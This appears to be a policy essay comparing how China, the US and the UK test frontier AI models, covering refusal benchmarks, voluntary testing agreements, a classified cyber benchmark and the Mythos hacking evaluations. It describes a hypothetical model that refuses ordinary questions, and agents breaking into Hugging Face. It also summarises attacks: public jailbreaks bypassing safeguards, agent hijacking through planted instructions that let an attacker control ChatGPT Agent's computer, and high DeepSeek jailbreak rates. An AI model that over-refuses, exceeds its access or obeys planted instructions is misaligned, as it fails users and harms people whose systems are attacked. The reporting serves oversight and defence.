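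Lychee also refuses 288 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it refuses 24 of the 300 ordinary questions, and the limit is 15. The engineers find that Lychee has learned to avoid any mention of ethnic minorities, so it won't describe a festival in Yunnan. Under the standard, the bank of questions that a model should answer must include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass just by refusing every question on a sensitive subject. The engineers retrain Lychee to refuse less often. It now refuses only 11 ordinary questions, but it also refuses only 283 of the questions it should refuse, so it fails the other test. Most of the work in a real assessment is probably of this kind, adjusting which questions the model refuses until it passes both tests.

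Because the tests use random samples, a model near a pass mark can pass or fail by chance. If Lychee's true rate of clean answers were 90 percent, its score on a random 1,000 questions would usually fall between 88 and 92 percent, and it would pass about half the time. The standard sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a company whose model is near the mark could keep drawing new samples until one passed.

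Bit Wise notes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft, that developers can run every test in the standard themselves or choose an outside agency to do it, and that hardly any have chosen an agency. A developer that tests its own model writes the questions and marks the answers. The explainer also relays an anonymous Beijing tech worker's argument that companies may train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator. Like the EU's Model Reports, the assessment is the developer's own account of its model, but a Chinese developer must submit the questions along with the score, so officials can judge whether the questions are any good.

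### Whether officials test the models themselves

The strongest argument for the Chinese system is that officials can check this account themselves. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the filing. According to the article, the company gives the provincial CAC office accounts on its service so that officials can test the model before launch. If they dislike what they find, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, until they are satisfied. Lychee's makers, for example, would get a list of bad answers from Guangdong's officials and fine-tune the model to fix them.

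This evidence is thin. The lawyers and the author are unnamed. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, when the procedure was less than a year old and, according to the lawyers, constantly changing. The lawyers disagreed about important details. Some thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought those offices only forwarded papers to Beijing. Some had heard that the CAC paid outside agencies to do the testing, but none of these agencies is named. The CAC has published nothing on what it tests.

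Even so, the central claim is probably true. The lawyers had direct experience of the process, and the article treats the CAC's access before launch as settled even where it reports disagreement on the rest. Advice from NetEase, a Chinese technology company, is consistent with the claim. The company has told developers that provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires, and it recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it gains if the process sounds difficult, but its advice would be odd if officials approved filings without scrutiny.

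A test account gives officials about the same view as a customer, which specialists call black-box access. They can see what Lychee writes and, unlike customers, can also read its makers' keyword list and labelling rules. According to the accounts from 2024, they do not see the model's internal workings or get a version with its refusals removed. This access is enough to find out whether a chatbot insults a national hero, but it is much less useful for finding out what the chatbot could do for a skilled hacker who had got round its refusals.

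Scholars disagree about whether the filing system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made filing work like licensing. Sheehan's description fits better for companies that launch a new model. When a model from the water resources ministry cleared the process in August 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called it an "approval" in its headline, *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026). Zhang's description fits the lighter registration for products built on somebody else's model, so the two may have been describing different parts of the same system.

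App stores add to the pressure to comply. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect. The store told the developers that they lacked the permits required to operate in China. A company that skips the filing may therefore lose its customers before any official contacts it.

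### Inspections after launch

A provider's duty to disclose continues after filing. Under Article 19 of the Measures, a provider must cooperate when the authorities inspect its service. It must explain the sources and types of its training data, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors "necessary" technical and data support.

This is the closest Chinese equivalent to the EU's power to request information, but it has far fewer conditions. Unlike the European Commission, the Chinese authorities do not have to give reasons or set a deadline under Article 19. More than one regulator can also use the power. Seven bodies issued the Measures, including the ministries responsible for industry, education and public security, and each can supervise AI services within its own field. The authorities can order a provider that refuses to correct a breach to suspend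 its service.

If Lychee started giving users other people's phone numbers, an inspector could ask where the numbers came from, whether those people had agreed to the use of their data, and which filter should have removed them. Lychee's makers should have the answers ready, since the standard already required them to keep the records. Being able to answer such questions may be the most useful result of the filing paperwork.

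The word "necessary" in Article 19 is vague. A company could argue that explaining its algorithm is enough, while an inspector could insist on watching it run, and the Measures do not settle who would be right. The Measures do protect companies by requiring inspectors and anyone else involved in a security assessment to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. But they do not require officials to publish what they find, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials use the power or how much they demand under it.

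Article 14 also requires providers to report illegal content they discover, without waiting for an inspection. They must stop the content and correct the problem by retraining the model or taking similar steps. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the CAC stays in regular contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

A review before release can't cover later changes to the model, so this contact has to make up for that weakness. Lychee's makers might update it every few weeks. The standard calls for the company itself to repeat the safety assessment after an "important" update, but doesn't define "important". Within a year, the Lychee that people use could be very different from the version officials tested.

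### The numbers and the newest rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reports that it had accepted 1,245 generative AI services for filing by 31 October 2026, and that local offices had registered another 955 products. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025.

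Registrations are growing faster. Local offices completed 46 in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 224 in September and October. A growing share of the AI services the Chinese public uses has therefore gone through only the lighter procedure. That is reasonable if the underlying models were checked well, and it saves officials from examining the same model hundreds of times.

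These figures don't show how strict the system is, because the CAC publishes only its acceptances. In May 2024 the news site 36kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed filing. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them, so some of the other 55 percent may never have been submitted, let alone rejected.

In September and October the CAC accepted 133 services, or about three every working day. Provincial offices share the work unevenly. *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), from the Beijing government, put the capital's share of filed models at 30 percent. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and cut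 companies' costs. The registrations have relieved some of the pressure, but at this rate reviewers can hardly examine every service in depth.

Delay also hurts companies. Bit Wise suggests that some may sell to businesses instead, where the requirements are lighter, or launch abroad while they wait. Strict review before release in China could then leave foreign users with the less tested version.

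Among other changes since 2025, the new standard dropped a clause in TC260-003 that required companies building on another company's model to choose one already filed. Some readers took that clause as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's open-weight Llama, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still pass the filing process if it fine-tuned such a model enough. Even without the clause, a company that fine-tunes a foreign model must still get its own product through the filing process.

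The standard also has a new part on models that run on a phone or laptop rather than on the developer's servers. These models need a safety module on the device that checks output against keywords, keeps logs and gets updates whenever the device goes online. Without it, the provider could not monitor the model once a customer had bought the device. Seven of the services filed in July and August were for phones, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Foreign companies go through the same process. In November Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

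In 2026 China also issued measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. 解 and colleagues treat these measures as the latest addition to a system that is now largely complete. By the end of October, at least one service of this kind had completed the generative AI filing.

### Content control and dangerous capabilities

Critics object that this system checks chatbots for the wrong things. CSET translated the 2024 draft standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, and its translators judged that the standard mainly aims to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. They included pornography, hate speech and defamation in that category, as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

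The final text largely supports them. The standard gives the political and discrimination risks much more weight than the rest, although only eight of the 31 risks are in the political group and most governments would worry about some of those, such as the promotion of terrorism. The keyword library and the refusal questions have to cover only the political and discrimination risks, and each of these risks needs at least 50 general test questions, compared with 20 for each of the others. None of the 31 risks mentions cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

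Instructions for a bomb would arguably count as promoting terrorism, or as content that other laws prohibit, so a sensible developer would put such requests in its refusal bank. But the test would only show whether the model declines them. Lychee could refuse all 300 forbidden questions and still be very good at finding flaws in a hospital's software, and a user might reach that ability by wording the request cleverly. The 2024 draft did not require red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving, and the assessment methods in the final version still consist of putting prepared questions to the model. The final standard does tell developers to watch for malicious inputs and to inspect their models for backdoors, but these measures do more to protect the model from attackers than to prevent it from being used to harm other people.

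AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) had gone a little further, with a sentence telling providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. It names AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that could help to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The sentence set no test or pass mark. The 2024 draft of the national standard and the final version both left it out. Developers lost a warning rather than a requirement, but removing it was still strange when models were getting better at most of what it described.

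Chinese work on these dangers has continued outside the filing system. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Two months later the standards committee behind the filing standard released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to build weapons. So the criticism is unfair to Chinese safety research as a whole, but it still applies to the filing system, because both frameworks are guidance and neither added a test that Lychee would have to pass.

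The CAC could add a test for dangerous capabilities without a new legal power, because it already sees models before the public does and can require developers to retrain them. It would need a version of each model with its refusals removed, testers who know how to attack software or assess biological risks, and several weeks per model. It could not do this for three services every working day, but it could for the handful of Chinese developers with the most capable models. The risk-based filing that the CAC was considering in 2024 would be a natural way to identify them.

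## US testing agreements and the case for voluntary access

China's filing tests leave out dangerous abilities such as hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focuses on those abilities and often tests models before public release, but it can do so only if the developer agrees.

Agreements can start quickly. CAISI's predecessor announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and by November it had published results on a new model. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The EU's AI Office got its powers two years after the first agreements were announced and has not yet ordered access to a model. Agreements are also easy to revise, and NIST, which houses CAISI, emphasises that the latest ones are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. The European Commission needed a regulation before it could tell a developer to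 turn off its logs. An American tester can ask for the same thing by email, although the developer can refuse.

A developer may be more candid with a tester that cannot fine it. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA's confidential system because they would be slower to admit them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. Similarly, an engineer might show CAISI a test that went badly if the worst likely result is a request to fix the model. But the aviation system works alongside a regulator that can inspect any airline. No regulator with that kind of power works alongside CAISI, so a company can choose to withhold the test.

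Developers also benefit from giving the government access, because it has knowledge they lack. A company's engineers cannot write a good test of whether a model would help someone design a nuclear weapon, since the right answers are secret and few of the engineers are allowed to see them. Government scientists can write and grade that test, which gives a developer a reason to cooperate even if it doesn't fear legal action. This is a good argument for government testing but a weaker one for making it voluntary, because the same scientists could do the same work under a legal order.

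The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they allow deeper testing. Getting a model to do its best work takes skill, and its developers know which tools and instructions bring out its abilities. A company under an order could supply only the working connection the order specified and let officials conclude that the model was worse at hacking than it is. A company that wants to know how capable its model is will lend its engineers. No rule can make a developer's staff helpful, though the EU's rule against constraints that materially impede an evaluation can stop the developer from obstructing officials.

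On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order that AI companies test their models for safety and share the results, but the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued. Their survival is only a modest point in favour of voluntary agreements, because a statute would have been harder to cancel than an executive order, though Congress has not passed such a statute.

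The obvious weakness of voluntary agreements is that a company can decline to sign. Google, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement with CAISI until May 2026, 20 months after the first two agreements. Not all the companies that signed think agreements are enough. As 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and supports giving the government power to block a dangerous model.

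### What the agreements contain

The first agreements were memoranda of understanding, which set out what two parties intend to do, usually without creating legal duties. NIST announced them on 29 August 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would get access to major new models from both companies before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

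CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. According to MeriTalk, it did so to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST lists their purposes as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements", and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. The Commerce Department has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

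The new agreements were a change of direction for this administration. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) contrasts them with the administration's earlier policy of innovating fast and without guardrails in order to beat China. Officials now wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before companies put them on the market.

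Models with reduced safeguards are probably the most valuable thing developers provide under the agreements. Suppose the ordinary version of a model refuses 97 of 100 requests to break into a practice network, while a version without refusals tries every time and succeeds 40 times. A developer that saw only the first result might launch the model with too much confidence.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from across government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. Test questions can stay secret in a classified setting, which the EU hopes to achieve by having developers turn off their logs. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a company may have to install its model inside one, either by handing over a copy of the weights or by setting up secure machines that it controls.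 NIST did not say in its announcement which of these CAISI's partners do.

Testing also continues after release because companies update their models, attackers find new methods, and a model that was safe as a chatbot may be less safe once it can operate a computer.

The texts of the agreements are not public, and the announcements omit most of the key terms. They do not specify how many days before a launch CAISI gets a model, which models qualify, or what form the access takes. They also do not specify whether a company must wait for the results before launching, whether it can stop CAISI from publishing them, or how much notice it must give to leave the agreement. A company could therefore hand over a model two days before launch and still truthfully claim that the government had tested it. Outsiders can't tell whether two days or two months is normal.

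CAISI's independence has also come into doubt. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a White House directive to CAISI, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described as a serious blow to the center. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This weakens the argument from trust. A company can safely confide in scientists who cannot punish it, but it has to be more careful if they report to a White House that has used export controls against a developer.

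### What the testing has found

The first published result came in November 2024, when the American and British institutes reported on their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its biological knowledge, its abilities in hacking and in software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers tried to bypass the safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) that were already public, and most of them worked, so an attacker would not have needed to invent new ones. The testers noted that this was in line with earlier research on other AI systems.

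A month later the institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1. The US institute gave the model 40 public hacking exercises, in which it had to break into a practice system or crack a code to find hidden text. It solved 18 of them (45 percent), while the best of the older models tested solved 14 (35 percent). Chance could explain some of that difference, but o1 solved every exercise that any of the older models had solved, plus three cryptography exercises that none of them had. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the launch and cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

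These two reports are a fair sample of what early voluntary testing could do. They measured real abilities and compared them with a sensible baseline. They did not recommend for or against release, and neither institute could have delayed a launch if it had found something alarming. The results are also very dated by late 2026, since models now do far harder hacking than anything in those 40 exercises.

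The most convincing evidence for the cooperative approach comes from 2025, when CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and log in to websites for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI's engineers early access so they could learn how the system was built, and they then attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that seemed useless by themselves, because OpenAI's other defences would have stopped an attack. The engineers got past those defences by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, the planting of instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In some circumstances, an attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

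Cooperation seems to have helped at every stage in this case. Knowledge of the system helped CAISI find an attack that needed both ordinary hacking and an understanding of AI, and the company fixed the flaws faster than most regulators could have made a formal request. The case also shows why testing after release is useful, since the flaws were in a finished product and its surrounding software.

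Anthropic had a similar experience. It gave CAISI and the British institute several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, along with a model that had no safeguards. In September 2025 it described what the two institutes had found. One attack exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic redesigned the filter system instead of patching it. Both accounts come from the companies, which prefer to publicize problems they have fixed. If CAISI found a serious problem that a developer declined to fix, the public would probably not know.

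CAISI did not need an agreement for its most detailed publication of 2025, a September comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could download the models, run them without permission and publish what it liked. Using a common jailbreak, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. An agency that needs consent to test its partners' products but not its rivals' will tend to be more outspoken about the rivals, even if all its figures are correct.

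Those publications are few compared with the more than 40 evaluations. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report on an unreleased model could show people how to attack it. But CAISI could, without helping attackers, publish the names of the models it had tested, the dates, and whether the developer had acted on its advice.

The agreements also did not lead to a public government inquiry when one might have been most useful. OpenAI had been a partner for almost two years when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet Goyal and colleagues describe the visit by three researchers, on OpenAI's terms, as the only outside investigation. CAISI may have asked questions in private, but it had no right to require answers.

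### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

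Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary framework for access. They had to consult NIST, among other bodies. The order does not mention CAISI.

A "classified benchmarking process" measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and includes a threshold above which the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

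Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret US threshold with the EU's public criteria. Any company can work out before training whether its model will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, while an American developer cannot know whether its model is covered until someone with a security clearance tells it. However, the number of training operations is a crude guide to danger, and the American test measures the ability that worries officials. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below the threshold.

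The framework works roughly as follows. Suppose a developer is building a model that has become very good at finding software flaws, and wants to give a few banks and power companies access on 1 October so that they can repair their systems before its general release. Anthropic did something similar with its Mythos model, which was at first available only to a limited group of organisations to look for vulnerabilities, according to Gizmodo.

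The developer can first ask the government whether the unfinished model is covered. If the NSA decides it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to the banks and power companies, starting on 1 September at the earliest. In that time, officials and the company also choose together which "trusted partners" will get the model early. The company picks a later date for the public release.

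Under the order, a company can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it to trusted partners. News reports often describe this as a 30-day review before public release, but the government may see a model considerably more than 30 days before the public does. There is no minimum, so a company that offered a single afternoon of access would still be within the framework.

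The order doesn't define "access", which could mean an ordinary API or a model without safeguards. It does require protections for the developer, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, measures against disloyal insiders, and limits on how the government may use the company's intellectual property. Those limits will matter a good deal to companies because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and may want to use a model it has tested for hacking ability.

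The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If a model alarmed the NSA's testers, the order would give them no power to stop its release, so they could only try to persuade the company. The clause does not prevent Congress from creating such a requirement or remove any power the government has under other laws. Partly for this reason, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary "in form" while pointing to the substantial institutions the order builds around it.

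### The framework nobody else can read

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August an official told Axios that it had been ready by the deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day officials went through it with the industry. More than a dozen companies attended, according to 高, and some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

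The White House then decided not to publish the AI framework. Only companies in the process would see the details, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Classifying the threshold is defensible, but it is much harder to see why the number of days, the form of access and the confidentiality rules need to be secret too, since a foreign spy would learn almost nothing from them.

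On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the president to publish the framework. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and let the big ones shape the rules in their favour. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed among the open questions which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.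 Any limit on sharing matters to Britain, whose institute depends on American companies for most of the best models.

Nobody outside the process can say for certain which companies have joined the framework. The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants, but taking part in talks about a framework is a smaller commitment than handing over a model under it.

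One detail that became public is a large exception for open-weight models. 高 reports that, according to two people at the meeting, the president's advisers had told companies the government would not, for now, ask to test these models under the framework. The government loses less by waiting, since it can download an open-weight model once it is released. But a test before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because criminals can download the open-weight model on the same day and the developer cannot take it back.

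Other critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has said that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk. Conner's title goes further and calls the framework a de facto licensing system. If they are right, companies bear the burden of a licensing system without the published rules and right of appeal that normally come with one.

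### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding".

Trump argued on practical grounds for letting companies police themselves. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The models are complex, but his own Commerce Department had already tested them more than 40 times. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a better case, calling the Accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The Accord's text allows that turning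 its steps into law may make sense "over time", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four promises that each signatory makes. The company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from everyone doing this work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

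The companies that signed are not quite the same as those that let CAISI test their models.

| Company | Announced testing agreement with CAISI | Named by the AI Now Institute in the framework process | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Yes, 2026 | No | Yes |
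| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

The Accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

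These dates are for hiring people and holding meetings. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on December 31 and receive the first report a year later without breaking any promise.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Pascal's view gained some support the same week from a New York Times report, relayed by Duball, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before the Hugging Face breach.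 An auditor might have got those concerns a hearing if it reported to independent directors, but perhaps not if the company's managers controlled its contract.

None of the four promises or the December dates gives the government access to a model. The auditor gets access to the company and reports to its board. The White House asked for the audit but will see the report only if the company chooses to share it. The European Commission may have a better chance of seeing it, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, and their Model Reports to the AI Office must therefore include any available reports from outside evaluators.

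## UK testing agreements without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for three years without a legal right to access them. Like CAISI, it needs the developer's consent. Because most of the developers are American, in practice AISI also needs the White House not to object.

The arrangement started in June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech at London Tech Week that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). "Priority" access does not necessarily mean access before release, and the companies later took advantage of that kind of vagueness.

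### From Bletchley to the first complaints

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park. Ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, joined governments there in a statement on testing. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the statement as a non-binding deal to let the British government test the companies' latest models.

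In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants recognised the importance of working together on tests and acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. No company undertook to give AISI a particular model, to do so by a certain date, or to delay a launch until the results came in. Ministers nonetheless told the UK Parliament that companies had committed to work with the institute to allow pre-deployment testing, a much stronger commitment than the published text contains.

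In the statement, governments also accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". That wording is awkward for Britain because it gives the United States the first claim to oversee testing of American models. A later sentence protects the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy a model, but doesn't entitle them to test it before release.

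In 2024 Politico reported that developers were not keeping their promises. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models with AISI before deployment, and only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

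Clark had a point, because developers often change a model until shortly before launch. Testers may therefore have to choose between an early version that differs from the product and a final version that they can examine for only a few days. Even so, by the end of 2024 AISI and its American counterpart had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

### What the memoranda promise

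Britain has since signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. The memorandums are voluntary and not legally binding, and only a small part of each concerns AISI.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) is mostly about using AI in public services. In it, Anthropic and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, agree to keep researching the abilities and security risks of AI systems through Anthropic's existing partnership with AISI. The memorandum does not mention access to models before release.

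OpenAI's agreement followed in July and is no firmer. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will work together to understand and reduce security risks, and this work "may" include a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The company also agrees to explore investing in British data centres.

Only Google DeepMind promised access in writing. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published in December 2025, the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also share information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months, so it should expire around the end of 2028.

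Even this promise leaves out nearly all the terms a tester would want to settle. It doesn't specify whether AISI gets access before release, how many days it gets, whether the model arrives with its safeguards reduced, whom AISI has priority over, or who decides what AISI may publish. If Google DeepMind gave AISI a model on launch day, an hour before customers got it, a lawyer could argue that the company had kept its promise.

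The UK government also commits to little. It promises none of the companies money, and under the memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for government work. Still, ministers who want a company's data centres and a version of its chatbot for the civil service may be slow to complain in public when the company hands over a model late.

AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate research agreement on the same day. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two will publish joint work. One of their first subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought. The company had been testing its most capable models with AISI since November 2023, more than two years before the promise of priority access could have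 had much effect.

The wording of these memoranda is a poor guide to what AISI receives. Anthropic's memorandum has no access clause, yet in 2025 the company gave AISI a model without safeguards. The memoranda refer to AISI's existing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI but don't set out the terms of those partnerships, which probably matter more than the wording of the memoranda.

### What AISI found in Mythos

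AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say its pre-deployment tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Its best-known evaluation came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. AISI had early access, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

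The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles like those the US institute had given o1. AISI ran the harder exercises five times each and let the model use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

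Each exercise tests a single skill, while a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

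Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI also cautioned that this failure reveals little about the model's skill with industrial controls, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to cross first.

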